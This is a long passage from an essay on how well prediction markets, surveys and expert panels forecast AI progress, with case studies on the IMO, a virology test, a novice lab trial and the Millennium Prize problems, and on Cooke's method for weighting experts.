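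The students also needed practice. In one of the new markets, a share in state Z was worth 525 whenever Z came up. The first time, the average price was 230, less than the 262 a student with one clue should have been willing to pay. It was 428 by the fifth round and 531 by the sixth. Forecasters of AI rarely get six attempts at the same question. The experimenters also gave each clue to six people, who competed to profit from it, whereas a single person may know a fact about an unreleased model and say nothing.

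### Money, play money and no money

On Polymarket and Kalshi, people bet real money against each other. Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, and Kalshi is a regulated American exchange. Manifold is similar but uses play money called mana, and its users write the questions. Metaculus has no trading. Its forecasters state probabilities, and Metaculus describes two ways of pooling them. One is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The other gives more weight to people with good records and then extremizes the result, moving it closer to 0% or 100%.

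A lone specialist has little influence on Metaculus, where the virologist's 40% hardly moves the median, but in a market she can move the price as far as she is willing to pay for. Unfortunately, anyone else can do the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people with stakes in AI companies may want to distort prices, and that rich traders can do this most easily in long-range markets where few people trade.

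Few people trade on long-range questions because the bets tie up money. The virologist expects her $29 to become $39, a gain of 36%, which is excellent if the question settles in six months but only about 1.6% a year if it settles in 20 years. In a savings account at 4% interest, $29 would grow to $63 over those 20 years. Even if she is certain that her estimate is better than the market's, she is better off not trading.

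Most betting on prediction markets is not about AI. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, reports that sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. The two sites had a few dozen markets on AI, with about $25 million in bets in total, mostly on which company would have the top model on a given date. According to the article, these markets are too poor in quality to help anyone make a decision. For example, Kalshi's weekly market on the best AI is settled using a website where users vote for the answers they like. Neither site had a market where a virologist could bet on what she knows about AI's abilities in her laboratory.

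### Insiders and the last forty hours

Early in 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee accused of betting on inside knowledge, and journalists then looked for signs of similar trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 bets from 60 accounts since March 2023 as suspected insider trades, based partly on the accounts' ages, trading histories and bet sizes.

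The most striking group, according to Gizmodo, was 13 accounts with no earlier activity that bet $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that they appeared in the 40 hours before the launch. OpenAI hasn't revealed what the dismissed employee traded, so nothing public links that person to these accounts. A flagged account may also belong to someone who guessed well.

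If the 13 accounts belonged to insiders, private knowledge reached the price less than two days before it became public. Insiders have good reasons to wait, since a launch can slip and turn an early bet into a loss, and a late bet ties up money for only a few days. The bets were also about a launch date, and a leak about how well an unreleased model could find software flaws would have been much more useful to the security researcher. Reports of this case show no sign of such a leak.

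Prediction markets used to welcome traders with inside information. Gizmodo quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praising the site because "it creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen confidential information, and an American regulator promised prosecutions. The ban is fair to the other traders and to the companies, but it means the people with the most relevant knowledge of AI can't legally bring it into the price by trading.

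Prediction market prices give poor warning of sudden events. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, dated 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes, by their first report on the web. One day before that report, Polymarket's prices correctly indicated only 56% of the events. Prices were correct for all 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions by central banks.

This is compatible with Polymarket's claim to be about 90% accurate a month ahead, because most events that people bet on don't happen. Fan and colleagues found that 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets settled as "no". If traders got all 74 of those right in a set of 100 markets, they could miss ten of the 26 events that did happen, more than a third, and still be 90% accurate.

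Traders were also much better at judging whether something would happen than when. A week before the American strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, a share that paid out if a strike came by that date cost 20 cents, while one that paid out if a strike came by the end of December cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely, but gave it only about a 27% chance (0.20 ÷ 0.75) of coming within the week if it came by the end of December. Across 282 sets of markets, each covering one question with several deadlines, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing.

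Insiders seem to bet mostly on timing. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved questions about whether something would happen by a certain date. Fan and colleagues found that a small group of large accounts earned money on timing, but that their trades didn't help predict an event within days once the current price was known. A cross-field jump has no scheduled date, so it resembles the strikes more than the interest-rate decisions, and far fewer people bet on it.

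### Olympiad gold in 2025

The best-documented AI question on these sites asked whether AI would win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, the price fell steadily as more people joined:

| Traders so far | Chance of gold |
|---|---|
| 52 | 77% |
| 142 | 69% |
| 216 | 52% |
| 294 | 44% |
| 318 (July 9, the day before the scheduled start) | 38% |

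On July 19, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard (Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The model took two exams of four and a half hours each without internet access, which fits Manifold's rules. If the question resolves "yes", the early price of 77% gets a Brier score of 0.05. The last price, set after the crowd had grown sixfold, gets 0.38, which is worse than always saying 50%.

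The traders had reason to sell, because leading models had scored below 5% on the American qualifying competition that spring. Commenters on the market discussed this at length. But traders could test only public models. The models that reached gold were unreleased, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that no public model did as well.

The result also depended partly on luck. OpenAI's and Google's models each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were easy or medium by Olympiad standards, and only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems at that level. With the usual two hard problems, the same models might well have missed gold, so the 38% forecast was more reasonable than it looks.

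When Manifold was near 70%, a trader there remarked that real-money markets were near 30%, but the questions were different. According to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records, Polymarket's version would settle as "yes" only if either the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad showed that an AI had won. About 930 people traded roughly $1 million on it. In the last recorded trades, months after the OpenAI announcement, "yes" shares sold for a tenth of a cent.

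Anyone who bought "yes" on Polymarket because they expected AI to reach gold was right about AI but still faced losing nearly all the money they had bet. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) settled as "no" ten days after the announcement. An organiser who averaged the 70% and the 30% would have been combining answers to different questions, so the gap between them isn't evidence that real money makes people more cautious than play money.

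Polymarket used the same two sources for its 2026 question. According to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, 99 people had traded about $6,000 on it when "yes" was priced at 82 cents.

### The record on AI questions

Metaculus has the longest record of public forecasts on AI. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a prize tournament there, with 111 questions about AI progress over horizons of six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had settled by June 2023.

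Forecasters underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks. They overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures such as the value of technology companies. Prieto found no overall bias because these errors offset each other. A single index of AI progress built from these questions would therefore have looked well forecast, even though forecasters had underestimated how much AI's abilities would improve. Prieto doubts that some of the other measures are informative about AI, since one of them tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

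The forecasts were only slightly better than guessing. Prieto used a logarithmic score, on which spreading probability evenly over all possible answers earns 0 and higher is better. The tournament's forecasts averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. Questions with more forecasters didn't get better forecasts, though every question had at least 25. This would be expected if the forecasters' errors were highly correlated.

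An earlier, smaller Metaculus series suggests that the choice of people matters more. Its forecasters, a mix of the site's best performers and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on questions of the same type, but there were only 11 questions and they may have been easier.

This record is old, since most of the tournament's questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. More recent assessments differ slightly in what they cover. The forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI scored came from a survey, and Asterisk's article reports scores for 5,703 settled markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, mostly on subjects other than AI. Markets with more betting were more accurate only if they ran for at least 90 days. Accuracy on the useful questions improved until early 2025 but not since, although both sites have grown enormously.

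Asterisk gives an example of a jump in a thin market. During the pandemic, Kalshi ran weekly questions about case numbers, with an average of about $8,000 in bets on each. One was whether Germany would pass 35,000 COVID cases in the last week of December 2021. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the price was 3%, but the question settled as "yes". Virologists would have understood what a more contagious variant meant for Germany, but with so little money in the market, they had hardly any reason to trade.

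## Virology, laboratory work and research mathematics: forecasts that crossed fields

A virologist could have foreseen Germany's Omicron wave without help from any other field. Forecasting when AI will match virologists is harder because few people know both what makes virologists' work difficult and how fast AI models are improving. The same problem arises in forecasting how much a chatbot helps a beginner in a laboratory and when AI will solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Forecasters were wrong on all three questions, expecting too much of AI on one and too little on the other two.

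### A test for virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory problems. Each describes a situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists contributed the questions from their own experience, and other experts reviewed them. SecureBio, the pandemic-prevention organisation that built the test, then dropped any question that a non-expert could answer with a web search. SecureBio wanted to measure know-how people pick up from colleagues rather than from textbooks.

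For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most expected it to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The error mattered because the same people's risk forecasts depended on the date. Their median forecast for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team in early 2026. A person's overall forecast should equal the average of their forecasts with and without the event, weighted by how likely they think each case is. Someone who gave both figures could therefore allow at most a 20% chance that AI would match the team in time, since 0.2 × 1.5%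 is already 0.3%. The two medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough check, but it fits the dates they gave and means that the 0.3% was out of date before most readers saw it.

Forecasters could have found the evidence to correct the date in a public product. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their individual specialties. By April 2025, o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their matched questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out before the reasoning models of late 2024, so forecasters could have expected its result without foreseeing a new training method.

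To notice the model's skill at virology, someone needed both the model and a set of hard virology questions with reliable answers. The people who built the models couldn't judge the answers, and the virologists who could weren't asking the questions. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken the test whether a model as good as they were would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but every one of them said they didn't use language models in their work.

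This case most resembles a pooled forecast that fails because the group's members have the necessary knowledge between them but never combine it. But talking to each other would not have been enough, because someone had to test a model on the questions. The panelists couldn't have tested o3, which reached the threshold only after they had answered, so they were bound to make some error about the top team. Even so, a panelist who knew that a year-old model already beat the median virologist would hardly have forecast that AI was more than five years from matching the best team.

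The survey did help researchers decide what to test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that they compared models with teams of virologists because the experts had said that crossing this threshold would raise the risk. The threshold was worth testing, even though the panel was wrong about when AI would cross it.

SecureBio's explanation of the result is also relevant to pooling. The correct answer to each question is the one several virologists agreed on, and individual virologists were worse than expected at identifying it. SecureBio suggests that a language model gives something like the crowd's answer because it has learned from papers, online forums and patents across the whole field. If so, the models had already pooled virologists' scattered knowledge, while the forecasters still assumed that AI could not acquire each virologist's know-how.

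### Beginners with and without a chatbot

A model that gives good advice on paper may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in a randomized trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet but not language models, while the other could use both. Active Site had removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models.

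Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median forecasts with the results:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
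| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. If Active Site split the novices evenly, the results correspond to five successes among 76 people and four among the 77 who had language models. The difference isn't statistically significant, and a trial of this size can't rule out a modest benefit. If the true success rate with language models were 10%, four or fewer people would still succeed in about one trial in ten. If it were 27%, the median forecast, that would happen in about one trial in a million.

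The virologists were furthest off, but their forecasts don't suggest that they overrated AI more than the others did. Their median forecast was 10 points higher for novices with language models than for novices with only the internet, and the superforecasters' was 8 points higher. Most of the virologists' error was already in their forecast for the internet-only group, where they expected 30% and the result was 6.6%. They overestimated how many beginners could do the work, which was a question from their own field. Perhaps people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn, though nobody has tested that explanation here.

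The ranking is tentative, because only 17 virologists took part and none of the differences between the groups of forecasters reached statistical significance. The closest to significance was the gap between the virologists' 40% and everyone else's 20%, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the order of the groups stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the samples. The superforecasters probably did better, but this is one trial.

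It is hard to name anyone who had the missing knowledge and could have been asked for it. People who train novices have seen them struggle, but normally with a supervisor at hand. Active Site's staff watched the novices every week, but asking them for a forecast would have amounted to asking for the result.

When SecureBio published its test results, it considered the objection that a person needs considerable expertise just to ask a useful question about a failed experiment. It partly agreed but argued that tutorials and the models themselves could teach a beginner enough to ask one. The trial suggests that the objection was stronger than SecureBio thought.

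No way of averaging the forecasts would have helped, because every group's median for novices with language models was at least three times too high. Extremizing from 12%, the forecast without AI, would have increased the error by pushing the 27% forecast even higher.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also forecast the results of repeating the trial with newer models. The median forecast for novices with language models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, and the middle half of the answers for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%.

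Parry and colleagues describe the narrower ranges as greater consensus, but that consensus rests on a single measurement of models from mid-2025. If a new model helped beginners much more than earlier models did, nearly the whole panel would be wrong by the same amount. The forecasters may already have made that mistake once, with the virology test.

### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems

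In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven mathematical problems. By 2025 people had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Several groups of forecasters then tried to predict when AI would solve another, but they did not all answer the same question.

On Metaculus, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, covered only the months before July 2025. The play-money market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* required a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that Clay had accepted. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, by isinlor (2020) on Metaculus, was about whether AI would solve the next problem before humans did. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires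 an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* covers a prize that Clay gives to anyone, human or not, and excludes disproofs.

There are also two surveys, one by LEAP from August and September 2025 and one by AI Impacts from December 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports the result of the AI Impacts survey.

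| Question | Asked | Forecasters | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solution before July 2025 | November 2024 | 73 on Metaculus | 1% |
| AI solves an open problem like these | December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | Median about 2054 |
| AI solution before 2030 | July 2025 | Play-money traders | 31% |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve one | August–September 2025 | 277 LEAP experts | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
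| AI solves the next one | November 2025 | 230 on Metaculus | 38% |
| Independent AI, peer-reviewed proof | June 2026 | 17 on Metaculus | Median December 2035 |
| Clay awards any prize before 2030 | June 2026 | Market traders | 38% |

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a smooth outside force can make a fluid that starts at rest reach unlimited speed in a finite time, at which point the equations break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. Checking it with the program Lean took another 17 hours.

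The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI in about six weeks, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). A year earlier, Metaculus forecasters had forecast a solution in December 2059.

### When a solution counts

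None of this has settled LEAP's question, which counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says it is. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) sets three conditions for considering a solution. A qualifying journal or similar outlet must have published it, at least two years must have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in 2027, Clay can consider it in 2029 at the earliest. For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award, and a similar delay would put the next prize in 2034.

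OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, but this makes little difference because Clay doesn't accept direct submissions. Somebody still has to publish the proof in a qualifying outlet.

The experts' 10% for 2027 will therefore almost certainly score well. The question could settle "yes" by then only if a solution had been in print by the end of 2025, so it should settle "no" and give the experts a Brier score of 0.01. If the institute had asked whether AI would produce a correct proof by the end of 2027, the same 10% would have scored 0.81. One could say the experts were not wrong, because they were forecasting the committee's delay as well as the mathematics.

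That defence works only if they had the committee in mind, and the 10% suggests that most didn't, because anyone who applied the two-year rule would have answered close to zero for 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many of the panelists with low forecasts did raise the rule, saying it made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. But the median expert seems to have been forecasting mainly the mathematics, in which case the 20% for 2030 was a real underestimate.

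The rule also doesn't explain the low forecasts for 2040. A quarter of the experts gave AI less than a 30% chance of helping to solve a problem by 2040, though Clay would have time to recognise a proof from 2026 even with a seven-year delay. AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of 2054, and their question doesn't appear to have required recognition by a committee.

The experts' figures for 2027 and 2030 are close to what the past record of human solutions would give. People had solved one problem in 25 years. If solutions keep arriving at that average rate, the chance of at least one more within t years is:

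1 − e^(−t/25)

From September 2025, a constant rate of one problem every 25 years gives a probability of about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts said 10%, 20% and 60%. The close match for the first two dates may be a coincidence, but many panelists with low forecasts cited the record of one problem in 25 years. If others started from it too, their near-term forecasts in effect assumed that AI would not change the rate of progress.

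### One superforecaster and a remark by Demis Hassabis

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that he first checked what "solved" meant, and put 2027 almost at zero because of Clay's two-year rule. He thought the one past solution hardly counted as rapid progress, since the problems were on average about a century old. He also tried not to give too much weight to the problems' reputation, because tasks people find extremely hard can be easy for a computer.

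The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a claim that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made in January 2025. Hassabis said the company was working with a team of mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems, and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Later press coverage identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Mayland can't judge a proof about fluids, so he asked himself whether Hassabis was a serious person or was exaggerating. "Nobody's going to know everything about everything," he told the interviewer, so a forecaster's job is partly to filter out nonsense.

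When he learned that the median expert and the median superforecaster had both given about 20% for 2030, he said he had expected the other forecasters to give the remark more weight. He acknowledged that the fine print might have lowered their forecasts. He added that "we aren't all forecasting on the same information", since someone who never saw the remark would approach the question very differently.

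Comparing Mayland's forecasts with the experts' gives a rough estimate of how much Hassabis's remark affected his forecasts. In odds, Mayland's 40% for 2030 is about 2.6 times the experts' 20.4%. Multiplying the odds of their 60% for 2040 by the same 2.6 gives 80%, which matches his forecast. His forecasts therefore look like the panel's plus one more piece of evidence. He named other influences too, so the remark can't account for the whole factor. If it did, and nobody else had known of it, circulating it would have raised the panel's forecast for 2030 from 20% to 40%. That would have been a large improvement, but the panel would still have thought a solution by 2030 less likely than not.

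Panelists with high forecasts frequently cited Hassabis's remark as strong evidence. Most of those with low forecasts didn't mention it, and some dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. A panelist choosing between the two could reasonably have trusted the institute's president, who, unlike Hassabis, wasn't selling AI.

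The panel therefore erred partly by failing to circulate a reason and partly by deciding to discount it. A Delphi panel could have circulated the reason, but its members would still have had to decide whom to believe. The remark was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, though it was OpenAI that solved the problem. That is good evidence that Hassabis understood how close the field was, but weaker evidence that DeepMind's own project was about to succeed.

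A second gap in the panel's knowledge concerned fluids. The official problem statement offers several versions, and version C allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Most specialists cared about the version without a force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) describes how the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent the past few years working out how to construct a force that triggers a breakdown. A specialist who knew their work and had read the official statement would have known that the prize problem could be approached by an easier route than its reputation suggested. An AI researcher would have known how well models do on proofs that a computer can check.

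Some of LEAP's more optimistic panelists came close to combining these, arguing that mathematics is easy to verify and that Navier–Stokes might suit AI-assisted numerical exploration. But LEAP had no separate group of mathematicians who might have pointed out the easier version.

### Caution, wording or secrecy

Forecasters may simply be too cautious about everything. In October 2026, Todd, a LEAP panelist, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everybody had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, and AI experts did somewhat better. In early 2025 Todd had argued in an article that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing the hype. Even he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off".

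The forecasters' errors did not all run in the same direction, so a general habit of caution doesn't explain them. All three groups overestimated how much language models would help novices in the laboratory. XPT participants underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but, the Forecasting Research Institute found, overestimated progress in climate technology. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Forecasters who gave AI a 1% chance of solving a Millennium problem before July 2025 were right. The AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one during 2025, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false.

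A narrower claim fits the evidence better. Forecasters may underrate what AI can do alone on work with checkable answers, such as proofs and test questions, and overrate how quickly people will get results by using it. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Revenue fits this idea less well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July.

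Todd identifies three specific errors behind his cautious forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the old one. The fast trend continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. When progress multiplies scores at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 4% may be only a few doublings from success. Finally, he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, which FrontierMath measures, and having new ideas, which he thought the Millennium problems needed.

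Many of LEAP's panelists made the same argument about new ideas. One mathematician contrasted olympiad problems, which gifted students solve in an afternoon using known techniques, with problems that "can consume entire careers without a solution". This distinction was sensible in September 2025, but people who know mathematics are more likely to draw it, so knowledge of the field may have pushed forecasts in the wrong direction here.

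The wording of the questions can't explain what happened in the virology test or the laboratory trial, because the forecasters knew exactly what would count. In mathematics, it explains much of the confusion over who was right. The Navier–Stokes proof would not count in the market on Solflare's list, because it shows that the equations can fail, and that market excludes disproofs. The Riemann proof may not count on Metaculus, where the AI has to work independently, because Alpöge proposed the initial strategy. It could still meet LEAP's less strict standard, which requires five specialists to agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without the AI.

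The Navier–Stokes result depended partly on the wording of the official problem, which allowed an outside force on the fluid. Within weeks, a group of mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to a fluid with no outside force, the version that most specialists cared about and that was still open at the time. Someone who had forecast a solution to that harder version in 2025 could fairly say that the September proof wasn't what they meant. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which AI solved ten weeks later.

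Secrecy explains why outsiders were surprised in September 2026 in particular. OpenAI began training the model that solved the problem on August 28 and set it to work on September 1. It was acting on a rumour, which no forecasting panel had heard, that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) traces the rumour to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had worked privately on related problems for almost a year, with heavy use of AI, and made a breakthrough on August 15. The rumour was wrong in detail, because their proof was about a frictionless fluid, but it led OpenAI to put thousands of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

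But none of this existed in 2025, so it can't explain why LEAP's experts gave 20% for 2030 or why AI Impacts' respondents forecast the 2050s. To forecast years or decades ahead, they needed a view of how fast AI was improving at mathematics, which they could have formed from public results. They didn't need to know which laboratory would get there or when.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician wrote that he would have recommended the disproof to a leading journal without hesitation. He bet that AI mathematics would not plateau soon and that solutions to many more hard problems would soon follow. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* lists another result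 from before September, Alpöge's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture with one of Anthropic's models.

The Metaculus forecast for an independent, peer-reviewed solution barely moved. Its median was August 2035 in the summer of 2025, June 2035 in November 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026, the month after the unit distance result. Only 17 to 20 people had forecast on the question each time, and some had probably not looked at it for months. The mathematician's reasons were public, but they could affect the median only if forecasters read them and updated their forecasts.

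## Finding and weighting the forecasters who know more

Suppose 20 panelists give a jump in AI progress a 5% chance, and a 21st, who has seen decisive evidence, gives it 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is 9%. An organiser who knew which panelist to listen to could do far better. To find that person, the organiser can test everyone on questions with known answers, check their past forecasts, or ask each panelist to predict the others' forecasts.

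### Cooke's test questions

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a testing method called the classical model. Organisers have since used it to assess nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease.

Experts first answer test questions from their own field, to which the organiser knows the answers but they don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers mark out four intervals, and over many questions the true answers should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

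The calibration score compares these shares with what happened. Let M be the number of test questions, sₖ the share of true answers that landed in interval k, and pₖ the share that should have:

T = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

T is 0 for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Cooke calculates it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

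Experts could get a decent calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. On each question it equals Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), where rₖ is the fraction of all plausible values that interval k covers. For a percentage, the answer "30, 50, 70" scores 0.55 and "40, 50, 60" scores 1.15. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the average information score.

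Suppose three people answer ten test questions about percentages, and each gives the same range every time:

| | Range given | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Security researcher | 40, 50, 60 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Virologist | 40, 50, 60 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

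The virologist loses nearly all her weight because six of the ten answers fell outside her ranges. Hanea and Nane (2021) use the same counts in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* and warn that the gap between calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.39 doesn't show that one expert is much better than the other. The weights still depend on that gap. If the security researcher and the mathematician had equal calibration scores, the security researcher would get about twice the mathematician's weight.

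Organisers usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, they score the pooled forecast on the test questions as if it came from another expert, and pick the value that gives it the highest product of calibration and information scores. In the example, a cutoff of 0.05 would remove the virologist, and one of 0.5 would leave only the mathematician.

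The test finds people who know how much they know, but not necessarily the person who holds a particular fact. The virologist may know why AI is about to master cell culture and still lose her weight in the combined forecast because she was overconfident on other questions. One version of the model helps a little by using each expert's information score on the question at hand instead of their average across all questions. If the security researcher gave narrow ranges on hacking and wide ones elsewhere, he would have about twice as much influence on hacking, but his calibration score would still be the same for every question.

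### Do the weights beat a plain average?

In an early comparison of 45 studies, Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes two problems with this result. The comparison judged the weights on the same test questions used to set them, and by the same formula that had produced them.

A fairer comparison needs new questions, but researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions that experts are hired for. They therefore set the weights using some of the test questions and judge them on the rest. Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time and found that Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the work to 40.

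Colson and Cooke (2017) argue in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that testing performance-based weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, so the pooled forecast should be 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as credible, so the pool gives tails only a 32% chance, and the researcher then scores it on the missing tail. Repeating this for each of ten tosses makes the pool look about a hundred times worse than it is.

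Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the test questions, in every possible combination, and judged them on the other 20%. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. The weighted pool typically scored 1.44 times as high as the equal-weight pool, compared with 3.36 times when the same questions were used to both set and judge the weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and Cooke's weights did better in 42.

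The weighted pool's advantage comes from narrower ranges. On new questions the equal-weight pool was slightly better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against the weighted pool's 0.43. Cooke and colleagues also used the same data to measure how far each method's best guess was from the truth. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave an error 1.65 times that of the weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool, which combined the experts' whole ranges. The equal-weight pool's error was therefore only about 13% larger than the weighted pool's.

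Combining whole ranges helped a lot in one of their examples. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their median estimates was 533, but both pools that combined whole ranges had medians close to the correct answer, 200. LEAP already asks its panelists for three percentiles on most questions, so it could combine their ranges without asking for more.

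Experts on the same panel often differ by more than chance would explain. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each panel's answers at random among its members, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. The differences are also large. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

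### Test questions about AI

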